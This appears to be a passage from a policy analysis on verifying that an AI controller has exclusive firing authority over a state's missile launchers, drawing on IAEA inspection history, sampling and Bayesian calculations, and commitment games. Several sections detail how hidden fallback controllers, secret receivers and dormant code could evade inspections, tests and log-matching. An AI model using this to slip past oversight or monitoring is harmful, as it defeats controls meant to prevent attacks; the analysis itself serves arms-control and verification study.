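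Yutong had also been open about its link. It sold remote diagnostics as a feature, and its system had just won an industry award. A state that wanted to hide a control path would make it silent and make it look innocent. Isolating a vehicle inside a mountain helps engineers find equipment that transmits, since any signal they pick up must come from the vehicle. It helps much less with finding a device that only receives.

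Tight integration makes the search harder still. An armed drone may have a satellite navigation receiver, a camera, a data link and a maintenance socket. Any of these can carry an order if the software is written to recognize one, and even the camera could receive one as a pattern of flashing light. If one computer reads all these inputs and also controls the weapon, a second path may be just a few lines of code, so inspectors checking the hardware against the parts list would find nothing extra.

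Ruter compared the functions of its current buses to those of a 2016 car and warned that the next generation would be more integrated and harder to secure. A new drone is probably more like those future buses than the bus tested in the mountain, though an old missile with a simple firing circuit might be easier to inspect than either.

### Examining only the parts that control force

Inspectors may need to examine only the parts of a weapon that can use force, as Mittelsteadt (2021) proposes in *AI Verification*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Mittelsteadt wanted to verify that a drone could not fire without a human decision. The hold-fire commitment requires nearly the reverse, that a launcher cannot fire without the attested controller, but both claims depend on where a firing command can come from.

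Many experts had assumed that inspectors would have to read all of a weapon's software, because any part they skipped might secretly control the firing. Few armed forces would allow that. Mittelsteadt divides the weapon into verification zones, which inspectors may examine, and quarantine zones, which stay closed. Applied to a launcher, the method would go like this:

1. The two states agree on the parts that can make the launcher fire, such as the igniter, its power supply and the chip that checks signatures. These form the verification zone.
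2. The guidance computer, the radar and everything else secret go into quarantine zones. Inspectors don't open them and assume that they may contain a hidden controller.
3. Inspectors trace every wire and data link that enters the verification zone.
4. The launcher fails if a command to fire could come from a quarantine zone.

The zones may still need to communicate. Mittelsteadt suggests putting a checkpoint between them. This small filter might let a navigation system send target coordinates but block any command to fire, and its code could be short enough for an inspector to read. On a launcher that obeys only signed orders, the signature check would be the checkpoint.

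With this method, inspectors could ignore a hidden controller in the guidance computer if it could not reach the igniter. They would have to search only the boundary of the verification zone, a much smaller task than searching the whole weapon.

Mittelsteadt concedes that many existing weapons are too interconnected to divide this way, so designers would have to build the zones into new weapons. For some weapons, it is also hard to decide what belongs in the zone. A missile in a launcher does nothing until its motor ignites, but a loitering munition attacks by flying into its target, so its engine and steering are part of the use of force. A zone that included the engine and steering would cover much of what the owner wants to keep secret.

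The state could also change the software as soon as the inspectors left. Mittelsteadt suggests that inspectors could record a fingerprint of the code and check the code against it later, or attach a sensor that picks up the faint electromagnetic emissions of the weapon's circuits and reports unfamiliar patterns. Research funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used nearly the same sensing technique to detect injected malware more than 99 percent of the time.

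Both remedies detect only changes made since the first inspection. If the second path was already there, the recorded fingerprint would include its code, and the pattern the sensor had learned to expect would include any emissions from it. Code that runs only when a secret order arrives would produce nothing unusual until the missile was about to launch.

More recent proposals still face these difficulties. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, considers showing a weapon's hardware design to a neutral party, who would confirm that the onboard AI has no access to the firing function. Every device of that class would then need some form of the same check. The researchers doubt that states would accept this, because almost any detail of a weapon's design can help an enemy counter it. Equipment like that proposed for inspecting nuclear warheads, which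 can confirm a claim without revealing the design, might reduce this risk.

Harack and colleagues also point out that an automated system elsewhere could send the command to fire, which would bypass a limit on the AI inside the weapon. Such a remote system is the main danger to the hold-fire commitment. They note that a weapon that depends on remote commands has to stay in contact, which is hard to guarantee in a war. This seriously limits a drone that needs constant guidance, but a missile launcher may need only one short message.

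Weapons could also keep logs for a neutral body to examine later. Each weapon would immediately send out a cryptographic fingerprint of its log, and the state would release the full log months or years later, when it was less sensitive. If the state altered the log in the meantime, it would no longer match the fingerprint. But an order that arrived by a hidden path might never enter the log, and a record of a surprise attack would come too late to help the neighbor.

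Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules for AI weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" after five years of serious effort. They expect rules for computing in data centers to become verifiable over the same period. These ratings are informed judgments about what is technically possible and what states would tolerate.

### Switching off the controller

The neighbor could also run a test that requires very little examination of the launcher's electronics. Technicians would replace the igniter with a lamp, so that an order to fire lights the lamp instead of the motor. Inspectors would then stop the attested controller and watch the lamp while the launcher's crew tried every other way of giving an order.

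If the lamp lit up, the neighbor would know that the launcher can fire without the controller. The test could also reveal things the state itself may not have known, such as that a launcher goes back to local control when it loses contact or that an old radio still works. It would therefore be worth doing even between two honest states.

A lamp that stays dark is much weaker evidence, because a cheating state would not use its hidden path during the test. Inspectors also could not find the path by trying every possible order. If the launcher responds to a secret 128-bit code and the inspectors can guess a billion codes a second, they would need about 5 × 10^21 years on average to find it.

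A fallback controller is designed to take over when the main controller is lost, but the test may still miss it because its designers can add other conditions. They could make it wait a week if tests last a day, or require an activation code from the general staff. Perimeter, as Blair described it, required a message from the general staff and signs of nuclear explosions as well as a loss of communications with the general staff, so cutting those communications in peacetime would not have launched any missiles.

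A launcher that an inactive fallback could command therefore passes the test as reliably as one with no fallback. Running the test inside a mountain would make it even less informative, because the rock would block the fallback's orders too. Shutting down every controller at once would be more realistic, but the state could not defend itself while they were off. It would probably agree only to short tests of a few launchers, and a fallback that listened for the main controller's signal would detect that the controller was still running the rest of the force and stay inactive.

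### How many launchers to inspect

Inspectors can't take apart a whole force, so they would choose a sample at random. Suppose the state has N launchers and has given k of them a second control path. Inspectors examine n launchers, and an inspection of an altered launcher finds the alteration with probability d. Their chance of finding at least one is about

1 − (1 − dk/N)^n.

Each inspection has a chance k/N of choosing an altered launcher and a chance d of then finding the alteration, so it finds nothing with probability 1 − dk/N. The chance that all n inspections find nothing is therefore (1 − dk/N)ⁿ. This is slightly too high, because inspectors would not examine the same launcher twice, but the error is small when they inspect only a small share of the force.

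For a force of 2,000 launchers and 60 inspections, the results are as follows:

| Altered launchers (k) | Chance that an inspection finds the alteration (d) | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 95% |
| 100 | 0.3 | 60% |
| 5 | 1 | 14% |
| 5 | 0.3 | 4% |

Sampling is much better at showing that residual control is bounded than that control is exclusive. If 60 perfect inspections find nothing, the neighbor can be fairly confident that the state has altered fewer than about 100 launchers. If d is 0.3, the same result lets the neighbor be equally confident only that the number is below about 325. In either case, five altered launchers would probably escape notice, and if they carry nuclear warheads, they may be enough for the attack that the neighbor fears.

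Repeated visits help if the alterations stay in place. Perfect inspections of 60 launchers every three months would have about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of five altered launchers within five years. Poor inspections are harder to make up for. With d at 0.3, inspectors who examined all 2,000 launchers once would still have about a 17 percent chance of missing all five.

The formula also assumes that inspectors get an independent chance to notice the alteration in each launcher. But the same engineers would probably have altered all of them in the same way. Suppose d = 0.3 means a 30 percent chance that the inspectors know what to look for. If they don't know, they will miss the alteration every time. Their chance of catching a state with 100 altered launchers is then about 29 percent instead of 60 percent, and opening more launchers can't raise it above 30 percent. The neighbor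 would then gain more from sending better inspectors than from inspecting more often.

The calculation covers only launchers on the state's list. An undeclared launcher cannot be selected, and finding one requires searching the country.

### What else the inspectors would learn

To raise d, inspectors have to look more closely at each launcher, which is also when they are most likely to learn how to defeat it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom agree to limit their weapons mainly because access that would reassure a rival also exposes weaknesses the rival could exploit in a war.

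In their model, one state may arm in secret and a rival tries to detect it. A deal without inspections is possible only if

δ [ λ + τ(1 − λ) ] G ≥ δλ(W − V) − c.

The right side is the temptation to cheat. An attempt to arm costs c and succeeds with probability λ. Success raises what the cheat can expect from a conflict to W, compared with the V it would get if the deal collapsed. The left side is the deterrent. G is the largest reward the rival can offer for compliance. The cheat loses it if the attempt succeeds, because everyone then sees the new weapons, or if the attempt fails but the rival detects it, which happens with probability τ. The factor δ, which is less than 1, discounts future gains and losses.

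A hidden control path would be harder to deter than the arming in this model, because it could stay secret even after the state finished building it. The expression in brackets would shrink to τ, so deterrence would depend entirely on the neighbor's ability to detect the path.

Inspections raise τ, but they may also shift the military balance. If the rival learns too much, it may be tempted to break the deal and use what it has learned. The inspected state will expect this and refuse access. Sometimes no level of access reveals enough for the rival while remaining safe for the inspected state.

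Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in three cases. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the Gulf War even though it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept broad limits without inspections. The most successful interwar agreement covered large warships, which states could count through ordinary espionage. During the Cold War, most agreements also covered weapons that each superpower could monitor without entering the other's territory.

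Unlike a battleship, a second control path can't be seen from outside. To find one, inspectors have to study the command system, the part an enemy would most like to jam or take over. The trade-off between verification and security is therefore likely to be severe, though Coe and Vaynman's cases concern the size and type of forces, not who can command them.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how better instruments could make agreement harder. Daley's example is a deal in which the United States and China could keep developing AI but would have to declare training runs above a certain size in advance and let them be monitored. The inspected state restricts access because it fears what a rival could infer from the data, including what future software might extract from stored records. The restrictions leave the rival uncertain about compliance, and politicians who dislike the agreement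 use this uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more access, which makes the inspected state more afraid of spying.

The same could happen with launchers. Suppose a new AI tool can detect a hidden receiver in an X-ray scan that human experts would have passed. The tool might also reveal which frequencies the ordinary receiver uses. A state that would have allowed X-rays before might now refuse them, and its neighbor would learn less than it would have from human experts reading the scans.

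Daley describes a mechanism but does not measure how often it operates. The mechanism depends on the inspectors' tools revealing secrets about as fast as they reveal cheating, which careful design might prevent. Such a design would need what Daley calls "filterability", meaning that the inspected state should be able to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and check what the inspectors kept. Daley considers it unproven that this would work against another state, even for computing.

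Verification zones are meant to achieve the same separation inside a weapon. Mittelsteadt expects states to keep their most secret technology out of any zone they know inspectors will open. Two rivals could go further and design the firing module together, so that inspectors who opened it would learn nothing new. The inspectors would still have to trace every wire entering the module, and some would come from equipment the state did not want them to see.

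## Ruling out undeclared controllers across a whole state

Inspectors can open the launchers a state has declared and check its list one entry at a time, but they can't inspect a launcher or command post that the state left off. Confirming that the list is complete would mean ruling out undeclared launchers and command posts across the whole country, including in places where the state says there is nothing of interest.

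Nuclear inspectors have worked on both problems for decades, so their record is the best guide to how well a neighboring state could search for hidden controllers.

### Declared and undeclared nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states keep their uranium and plutonium out of weapons. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state declares all its nuclear material and lets inspectors measure it. Until the early 1990s, inspectors concentrated on the declared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons program, part of it at a research center they had been visiting regularly. The agency's members responded with the additional protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places, including some where the state has declared no nuclear material.

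The IAEA reports separately on whether states' declarations are accurate and whether they are complete. It reported that 137 states had both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol in 2024. For 75 of them, the agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. For another 61, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether they had any undeclared material. The remaining state had an outdated protocol for countries with little nuclear material, under which the agency no longer draws any conclusion.

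The number of states with the stronger conclusion was still 75 a year later, with 63 states still under evaluation, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), which responds to the agency's report for 2025. The agency made nearly 3,000 verification visits in 2025, collected nearly 1,000 samples and bought more than 2,800 satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

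A state still under evaluation is not necessarily under suspicion, but the figures show that it takes a long time to become confident that a state has declared everything, even when its government has agreed to intrusive inspections. The stronger conclusion is also a judgment. The agency has searched in ways it considers adequate and found no sign of hidden material, which does not prove that none exists.

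The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains how the agency decides where to look. Analysts list the ways a state could obtain material for a bomb, including through secret plants. They estimate how long each route would take, using a model of an undeclared plant that experts from member states helped to define. The agency sets higher detection targets for short routes and those involving the most sensitive material. To find the hidden steps, inspectors visit suspicious places, while analysts at headquarters study trade, publications and other information.

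A neighbor could make a similar list for a hidden controller, which would need a computer, a way to make launchers obey it, a communication link and some target data. The agency classifies any route of two years or less as "near term", but a state that already had a spare controller and a copy of the signing key might need only an hour.

### South Africa's uranium

South Africa is the best-known case in which inspectors checked a declaration's completeness and were satisfied. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and gave the International Atomic Energy Agency an inventory of its nuclear material that fall, without mentioning that it had built a bomb. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that the country had made six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the treaty. The inspectors then had to establish that the highly enriched uranium in the inventory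 was all that South Africa had ever made.

They could do this partly by arithmetic. An enrichment plant separates natural uranium into an enriched product and a depleted waste, but it neither creates nor destroys atoms of uranium-235, the form that bombs need. If F is the weight of uranium fed into the plant, and f, p and w are the shares of uranium-235 in the feed, product and waste, the weight of the product should be

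P = F × (f − w) / (p − w).

Suppose a plant has processed 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which contains 0.711 percent uranium-235, into a product containing 90 percent and waste containing 0.3 percent. It should have made about 458 kilograms of product. If the waste really contained 0.35 percent, the figure drops to about 403 kilograms. The 55-kilogram difference is roughly enough for two bombs by the agency's usual measure, so a small error in the waste figure could conceal a weapon or create a false suspicion of one.

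The inspectors therefore needed the South African plant's operating records as well as the equation. The government supplied the records and let inspectors visit former weapons sites. In early calculations, some uranium-235 appeared to be missing, but after further work the inspectors judged that the plant's output was consistent with its feed. They found no sign that the inventory was incomplete.

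South Africa had ended its program and wanted others to believe it. A state making the hold-fire commitment would keep its missiles and still have military secrets to protect, so it would probably be less open. It would also have no equivalent of the plant records, because no physical law determines how many controllers an army should have.

### Iran's undeclared locations

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited three undeclared locations in Iran in 2019 and 2020 and found particles of processed uranium at each. In June 2025, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, reported in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that Iran had either not answered questions about the particles or given answers that were not technically credible, and that it had tried to clean up the locations. The agency concluded that the locations had been part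 of a secret nuclear program that lasted until the early 2000s, but it could not determine whether the uranium from that program was still outside its supervision.

The inquiry showed that Iran's declaration had been incomplete, but not whether anything was still missing. In February 2021, Iran stopped applying the additional protocol, which gives inspectors extra access. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that inspectors have since been unable to use that access anywhere in the country, and that without it the agency cannot give credible assurance about undeclared material.

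War then interrupted the checking of declared material. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has not let inspectors return to them. Shortly before the strikes, Iran told the agency about an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began, and the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is, according to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (Associated Press, 2026). *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (Murphy, 2026) quotes a complaint by four Western governments that the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge" about Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year and a half. Before the war, the agency had estimated this stock at 440.9 kilograms and verified all but eight kilograms of it.

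Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the American president threatens to attack its nuclear facilities. A state that had made the hold-fire commitment might say the same in a crisis, when its neighbor most wanted inspectors there. The interruption could also be harder to recover from than in the nuclear case, where returning inspectors can measure a store of uranium again. After a month away from a missile force, they may have to reopen every launcher to find out whether anyone has replaced a chip.

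### What to trace instead of uranium

Uranium is suited to inspection because the quantities have to add up, particles can remain for decades, and a bomb takes many kilograms. A control path has none of these properties. Copying a signing key leaves the original in place, so an inventory won't show a key missing, and erasing the copy may leave no trace.

Advanced AI chips are the closest substitute, because states can count them and only a few factories make them. Baker and colleagues divide the search for undeclared computing into finding secret work on computing clusters that a state has declared and finding clusters that it has not.

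For declared clusters, inspectors could measure how much electricity the chips use or record a sample of the data passing between them, then check whether the declared work accounts for all of it. For undeclared clusters, they could track chips from the factory to their destruction and inspect data centers during construction for hidden rooms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also favors tracking chips over trying to spot secret data centers, which may be well hidden or split among many sites.

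A simple fallback controller could escape both searches. Suppose a declared cluster has 10,000 chips and inspectors can account for 99 percent of its work. The remaining 1 percent equals the output of 100 chips running all the time, while a fallback that uses a fairly large neural network might need only eight chips. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small deployments could hide in the sensors' margin of error, and that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses.

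Searching for undeclared clusters wouldn't help much either. Eight chips fit in one cabinet, and Baker and colleagues suggest that chip tracking could exempt people who own small quantities. Scher and Thiergart would monitor even relatively small data centers, because several could jointly train a powerful model, but their example of a small-to-medium one has 5,000 chips. A fallback controller might not even need an AI chip. Any ordinary computer could follow a rule to launch a prepared list of strikes after losing contact with the main controller for an hour.

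The neighbor can't count on catching the state training the fallback's AI, even though training takes far more computing than use. The state could copy the AI it has already trained for its attested controller and remove the hold-fire condition. This might take a few minutes if the condition is a separate piece of code. If training had built the condition into the neural network, the state could probably weaken it with a much shorter round of further training.

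Keeping track of chips would still make some hidden controllers harder to build. A system meant to run an entire war, interpreting radar and satellite images and directing thousands of drones, might need a large data center. The neighbor could therefore limit how capable a hidden controller was likely to be, which matters if the neighbor fears a long campaign. But a surprise missile attack needs much less computing, because people can choose the targets months in advance.

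### Matching what forces do to what the controller ordered

The neighbor can also look for a hidden controller's effects. Its satellites and radars may detect launchers leaving their bases, drones taking off and missiles hitting targets. If the attested controller keeps a log of its orders, each of these events should match an order in the log.

Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, proposes a similar method for checking a ban on autonomous weapons. Under this ban, a responsible person would have to control every attack by an uncrewed weapon. Altmann, a physicist who studies disarmament, considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that a weapon can't attack by itself, because its owner could load new software after an inspection. Inspectors would instead examine attacks afterward:

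1. The control station records what the operator saw, the commands, the identities of the operator and commander, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. The weapon separately records when it fired.
2. Each device computes a hash of its record, the short fingerprint that attestation also uses. The station sends its hash to the weapon immediately after the attack, which shows that they were in contact.
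3. Inspectors collect the hashes on regular visits, while the state keeps the full records.
4. Months later, an international organization picks some attacks, asks for the full records and checks them against the hashes.

The organization could investigate attacks chosen at random or because something looked wrong, such as a weapon reacting faster than a person could or a swarm splitting into more groups than its operators could plausibly have controlled. Altmann expects the equipment to be cheap, since armed forces already record their remote attacks, but says researchers still need to study how states might cheat.

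The hold-fire commitment would require evidence that the attested controller gave the order. The timing would also have to be stricter. In Altmann's scheme the devices store the hashes around the time of the attack, and the state owns those devices. A state that could tamper with them might fire first and invent a suitable record a few minutes later. To prevent this, the controller could commit to each order before any weapon acts on it. It would combine the order m with a random number r, compute

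c = H(m, r),

where H is the hash function, and send c to the neighbor before sending m to the launcher. When the order was no longer sensitive, the state would reveal m and r. The neighbor would check that they produce c, that c arrived before the launcher moved, and that m matches what the launcher did.

The random number is necessary because military orders are short and predictable. Without it, the neighbor could compute the hash of "launcher 17, move to site B" and of every other likely order until one matched. A sudden burst of messages would also warn the neighbor that something was about to happen, so the controller should send the same number of messages every minute, most of them blank.

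The blanks give the state a new way to cheat. It could fill them with orders for every movement that a hidden controller might make, then reveal only the ones it needed. Attestation helps prevent this. The state can't add its own commitments if the disclosed code commits only to orders that the controller really sends and signs each commitment with a key that never leaves the protected hardware.

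The neighbor could also ask for the information the controller had when it gave an order, then run its copy of the disclosed code on that information to see whether the code produces the same order. This would be stronger evidence than a matching log entry, although the state might consider its radar data too secret to share even a year later. The two states would also have to allow for the slightly different answers a neural network can give on different chips.

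The more movements a hidden controller causes, the more likely the neighbor is to notice one that has no order in the log. If the neighbor has an independent 20 percent chance of noticing each unlogged movement, it has about an 89 percent chance of noticing at least one of ten. The method could therefore expose a parallel controller that the state uses regularly, but not a fallback controller that causes no movements until a war starts.

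A mismatch may also be innocent. A driver might move a launcher out of floodwater, or an analyst might mistake one truck for another. The attested controller might not direct ordinary movements, since the hold-fire commitment concerns only firing. The two states would need rules for which movements to log, and a cheating state could claim that its unlogged movements were for repairs.

### What a clean search is worth

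Bayes' rule, which showed that attestation reports alone cannot reduce the neighbor's suspicion, also shows how far a search can. Let p be the neighbor's estimate, before the search, that a hidden controller exists, and let D be the chance that the search would find it if it did. If the search finds nothing, the new estimate is

p(1 − D) / [ p(1 − D) + (1 − p) ].

Suppose 100 states look equally suspicious and 30 of them have a hidden controller. A search that finds 80 percent of hidden controllers would miss six. It would also find nothing in the 70 states without one, so 76 states would pass, and each would have about an 8 percent chance of having a hidden controller. A search that finds only 30 percent would miss 21, so 91 states would pass and the chance would be about 23 percent, not much lower than the original 30 percent.

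Repeated searches help if they are independent. Three clean searches with D at 30 percent would lower the estimate from 30 percent to about 13 percent, and it would take 11 to lower it below 1 percent. In practice, if one search misses a controller because inspectors never examine that kind of place, the other searches will probably miss it too.

D may also differ greatly between types of controller. Suppose the neighbor's 30 percent consists of 10 percent for a parallel controller and 20 percent for an inactive fallback. Matching movements to logs might have an 80 percent chance of exposing the parallel controller and no chance of exposing the fallback. If all the movements match, the estimate for a parallel controller falls to about 2 percent, but the estimate for a fallback rises to about 22 percent, so the total is still about 24 percent.

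The starting estimate matters as much as the search. A more hostile neighbor might initially put the chance of a hidden controller at 70 percent. After a clean search with D at 80 percent, its estimate would still be about 32 percent, which is higher than the first neighbor's estimate before any search.

Nobody knows the right value of D. Nuclear experts can base their model of a secret plant on real enrichment plants, but there is no collection of discovered AI controllers to study. The neighbor could estimate D by having its own army hide ten dummy controllers and sending inspectors to find them. If the inspectors found three, D might be about 30 percent. It could be lower abroad, where the inspectors would have less access and the people hiding the controller would have more at stake.

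### Defectors and intelligence

People who know about a hidden controller may reveal it even when inspectors have no idea where to look. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence, and note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies. These methods depend on how many people know about the controller and how loyal they are, not on how much computing it uses.

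The two states could make it easier for people to report undeclared systems. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees confidentially see some of what their employer has declared, so a technician who maintains a receiver could notice that it was missing from the list. Regular private meetings with inspectors would make it harder for the state to silence that technician, and a reward might encourage reporting. The Associated Press reported that the United States recently offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear program, and that Iran complained to the agency about the offer. A soldier who told a foreign inspector about a secret command system would normally be committing a serious crime, so the state would have to promise immunity in advance, and many soldiers would doubt the promise.

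Large AI projects have many potential informants. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. But a simple fallback might involve only a few dozen people, whom the state could choose for their loyalty and keep under surveillance. Even Perimeter, a far larger system, stayed out of the newspapers for almost nine years after its 1984 test. Using AI systems as engineers could reduce the number of people further. Baker and colleagues suggest training these systems to report violations, but acknowledge that people could remove the training.

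Silence from informants is therefore only weak evidence of honesty. Suppose a real hidden controller has a 40 percent chance of leading to a believable defector within ten years, and an honest state has a 10 percent chance of producing a believable liar. If no one comes forward, the neighbor's estimate that a hidden controller exists falls from 30 percent to about 22 percent. If someone does, it rises to about 63 percent, which is alarming but far from certain. False reports can have grave consequences. Before invading Iraq in 2003, the United States relied on an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, whose account of mobile germ-weapon laboratories was false.

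A tip is much more useful if inspectors can check it. In 2018 Israel's prime minister publicly named Turquzabad, one of the three Iranian locations, as a secret nuclear warehouse. Inspectors took samples there the following year and found uranium particles, even though Iran had tried to clean the site. A neighbor relying on the hold-fire commitment would want a similar right to visit undeclared places at short notice. A hidden controller would be easier to remove than uranium, since the state could drive it away or erase its memory before the inspectors arrived. Inspectors would have a better chance of confirming a tip about receivers built into hundreds of launchers, because the state could not remove the receivers overnight.

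Intelligence agencies can search without the state's permission, but they may be unable to show their evidence to a neutral verifier without exposing a source. A spy or hacker who gets far enough into a command network to find a hidden controller may also be able to disable the declared one, so a state that discovers the intrusion could reasonably take it for preparation for an attack.

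## What a commitment is worth when exclusivity is uncertain

A search for hidden controllers leaves the neighbor with an estimate, perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance that the state can fire its missiles without the attested controller. Whether the neighbor can still rely on the commitment depends on what the state has committed to do and how much harm a mistake would cause.

### Promises tolerate less doubt than threats

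A hidden firing path undermines a promise to hold fire, and a hidden blocking path undermines a threat of automatic retaliation. But threats can work despite a great deal of doubt. Suppose the neighbor would gain 10 from an attack that went unpunished and lose 100 if the state retaliated. If q is the chance of retaliation, attacking pays only if

10(1 − q) − 100q > 0,

which means q must be below 1/11, or about 9 percent. The threat therefore deters the neighbor even if it thinks there is a 90 percent chance that someone would block the retaliation.

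A large missile force may make a state's threats effective without any attestation, but the state may still need a great deal of proof to make its promises effective, because its neighbor suffers a large loss if a promise is false. Attestation would help more with threats that are hard to believe, such as a threat to start a nuclear war over a minor border crossing.

### How sure the neighbor must be

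Suppose the neighbor is deciding whether to stand down, for example by taking its bombers off alert. It gains 3 if it stands down and no attack comes, and loses 20 if an attack does come. If it stays on alert it gets 1, whatever the state does. With a as the chance of attack, standing down is better if

3(1 − a) − 20a > 1,

so a must be below 2/23, or about 8.7 percent.

The neighbor can tolerate a higher chance that a hidden firing path exists, because a state that has one might not use it. Suppose such a state would attack half the time, and a state without one can't attack because its controller holds fire. For the neighbor to stand down, the chance of a hidden path must then be below 4/23, or about 17 percent, so the neighbor must be more than about 83 percent sure that the controller has exclusive control over firing. A neighbor that started with an estimate of 30 percent for a hidden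 path would stand down if its search lowered that to 8 percent, but would stay on alert if a weaker search lowered it only to 23 percent.

The 83 percent depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Neighbor's loss if attacked | Chance that a state with a hidden path attacks | Confidence the neighbor needs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 96% |
| 20 | 50% | 83% |
| 20 | 10% | 13% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% |

A limit on the forces that can be controlled outside the attested AI could reduce the loss. If inspections show that missiles controlled through undeclared paths could do at most 5 units of damage, the neighbor can stand down even if it thinks there is nearly a 50% chance that a small hidden force exists.

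The commitment's value also depends heavily on how likely the state is to attack, but the neighbor has little evidence about that. A state might keep a hidden fallback only to retaliate. To rely on this, the neighbor would have to judge the intentions of the state's leaders, which disclosing the code was meant to make unnecessary.

### Reliance makes a hidden path more valuable

The calculation so far treats the chance of a hidden path as fixed, but the state decides whether to build one. A surprise attack would probably fail while the neighbor is on alert, so a hidden path becomes valuable only once the neighbor stands down.

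Let G be what the state expects to gain from a hidden path if the neighbor has stood down, and let c be the cost of having one, including the risk of discovery. If the neighbor stands down with probability s, cheating pays when

sG > c.

With G = 10 and c = 2, the state has a reason to cheat if its neighbor always stands down. If the neighbor expects cheating, it will stay on alert, and the hidden path will be a waste of money. But if the state then gives up the path, the neighbor can safely stand down, which gives the state a reason to cheat again.

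In the only equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side would want to change alone, both sides act unpredictably. The neighbor stands down 20 percent of the time, and the state cheats about 17 percent of the time. The neighbor's average result is then 1, the same as if it had stayed on alert and ignored the promise.

Better inspections raise c. If c rises from 2 to 5, the neighbor stands down half the time instead of a fifth of the time, but the state cheats as often as before. The state stops cheating only when c exceeds G, which is 10 here. Suppose building a hidden path lowers the state's payoff by 1, and having inspectors find it lowers the payoff by another 18. The state then has no reason to cheat if inspectors have more than a 50 percent chance of finding the path, because 1 + 18 × 0.5 = 10.

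A search that is weak evidence of honesty can therefore still deter cheating if the penalty is large. But there may be no penalty large enough to deter a state from keeping a hidden path that could win a war outright. The model is also crude, because governments don't choose their alert levels at random, and some would keep a hidden fallback out of fear even if it had no value for an attack.

### Commitments that others see imperfectly

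Economists have studied similar problems among competing companies. A company that commits to a high level of output before its competitor decides may push the competitor to produce less. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that this advantage disappears if the competitor observes the commitment with even slight error.

An experiment by Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, used a game that shows why. The leader chooses between a committed action and an ordinary one, and the follower then yields or resists. The first number in each cell is the leader's payoff:

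| | Follower yields | Follower resists |
|---|---|---|
| Leader commits | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader acts ordinarily | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The follower does best by yielding to a committed leader and resisting an ordinary one. If the follower sees the leader's choice perfectly, the leader commits and gets 4.80.

Now suppose the follower sees only a signal, which is wrong 1 percent of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader will commit, it will dismiss any signal to the contrary as an error and yield anyway. The leader can then act ordinarily and get 6.40. The follower can work this out, so it can't be certain that the leader will commit. If neither player randomizes, the only equilibrium is for the leader to act ordinarily and the follower to resist, which gives the leader 3.20.

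*Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) answered that players may randomize. In one equilibrium of Huck and Müller's game with 1 percent noise, the leader commits 99 percent of the time. The follower always yields after a signal of commitment and yields about half the time after the other signal. The leader's average payoff is about 4.78, so the noise lowers it only slightly.

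The experiment supported van Damme and Hurkens, at least once the leaders had some practice. Each version had 20 leaders, who played five rounds against different followers. With 1 percent noise, 13 leaders committed in the first round and 19 in the fifth. With 10 percent noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. States would be more like the leaders in the first round, because they get no practice games and may not survive a bad result.

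Bagwell's argument also needs a follower who can dismiss any bad signal as an error. Inspectors who find a working second radio wired to a launcher's igniter can't do that, because they have conclusive evidence of cheating. If the follower in this game had a chance D of obtaining such proof and never received a false alarm, a leader who cheated would average 6.40 − 3.20D. Keeping the commitment would be at least as good as cheating whenever D is 50 percent or more.

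But much of the evidence in the military case is ambiguous, such as an unlogged truck movement or a forgotten receiver. A neighbor already convinced of the state's honesty would tend to explain such evidence away, so Bagwell's warning applies better to it than to physical proof.

Maggi (1999), in *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information*, considered a leader with private information. According to Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2011), in *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages*, commitment can then affect the outcome despite the noise. The assumption of private information fits states well. A neighbor that doesn't know a state's war plans or fears can't predict whether the state will cheat, so the neighbor has reason to take the evidence seriously.

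Inspections also cost money. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, even a small cost of observing the leader removes the value of commitment. A follower that is sure of what it will see has no reason to pay to look, and a leader that nobody watches has no reason to keep its commitment. This result assumes perfectly rational players, and commitment regains its value in models with less rational ones. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse 2024) also finds an equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment when the follower can choose how precise a signal to buy. For a neighbor, the practical danger is that a parliament cuts the inspection budget after ten quiet years. The two states could reduce this danger by fixing the number of visits in the treaty and paying for them in advance.

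### Delegation with a hidden side agreement

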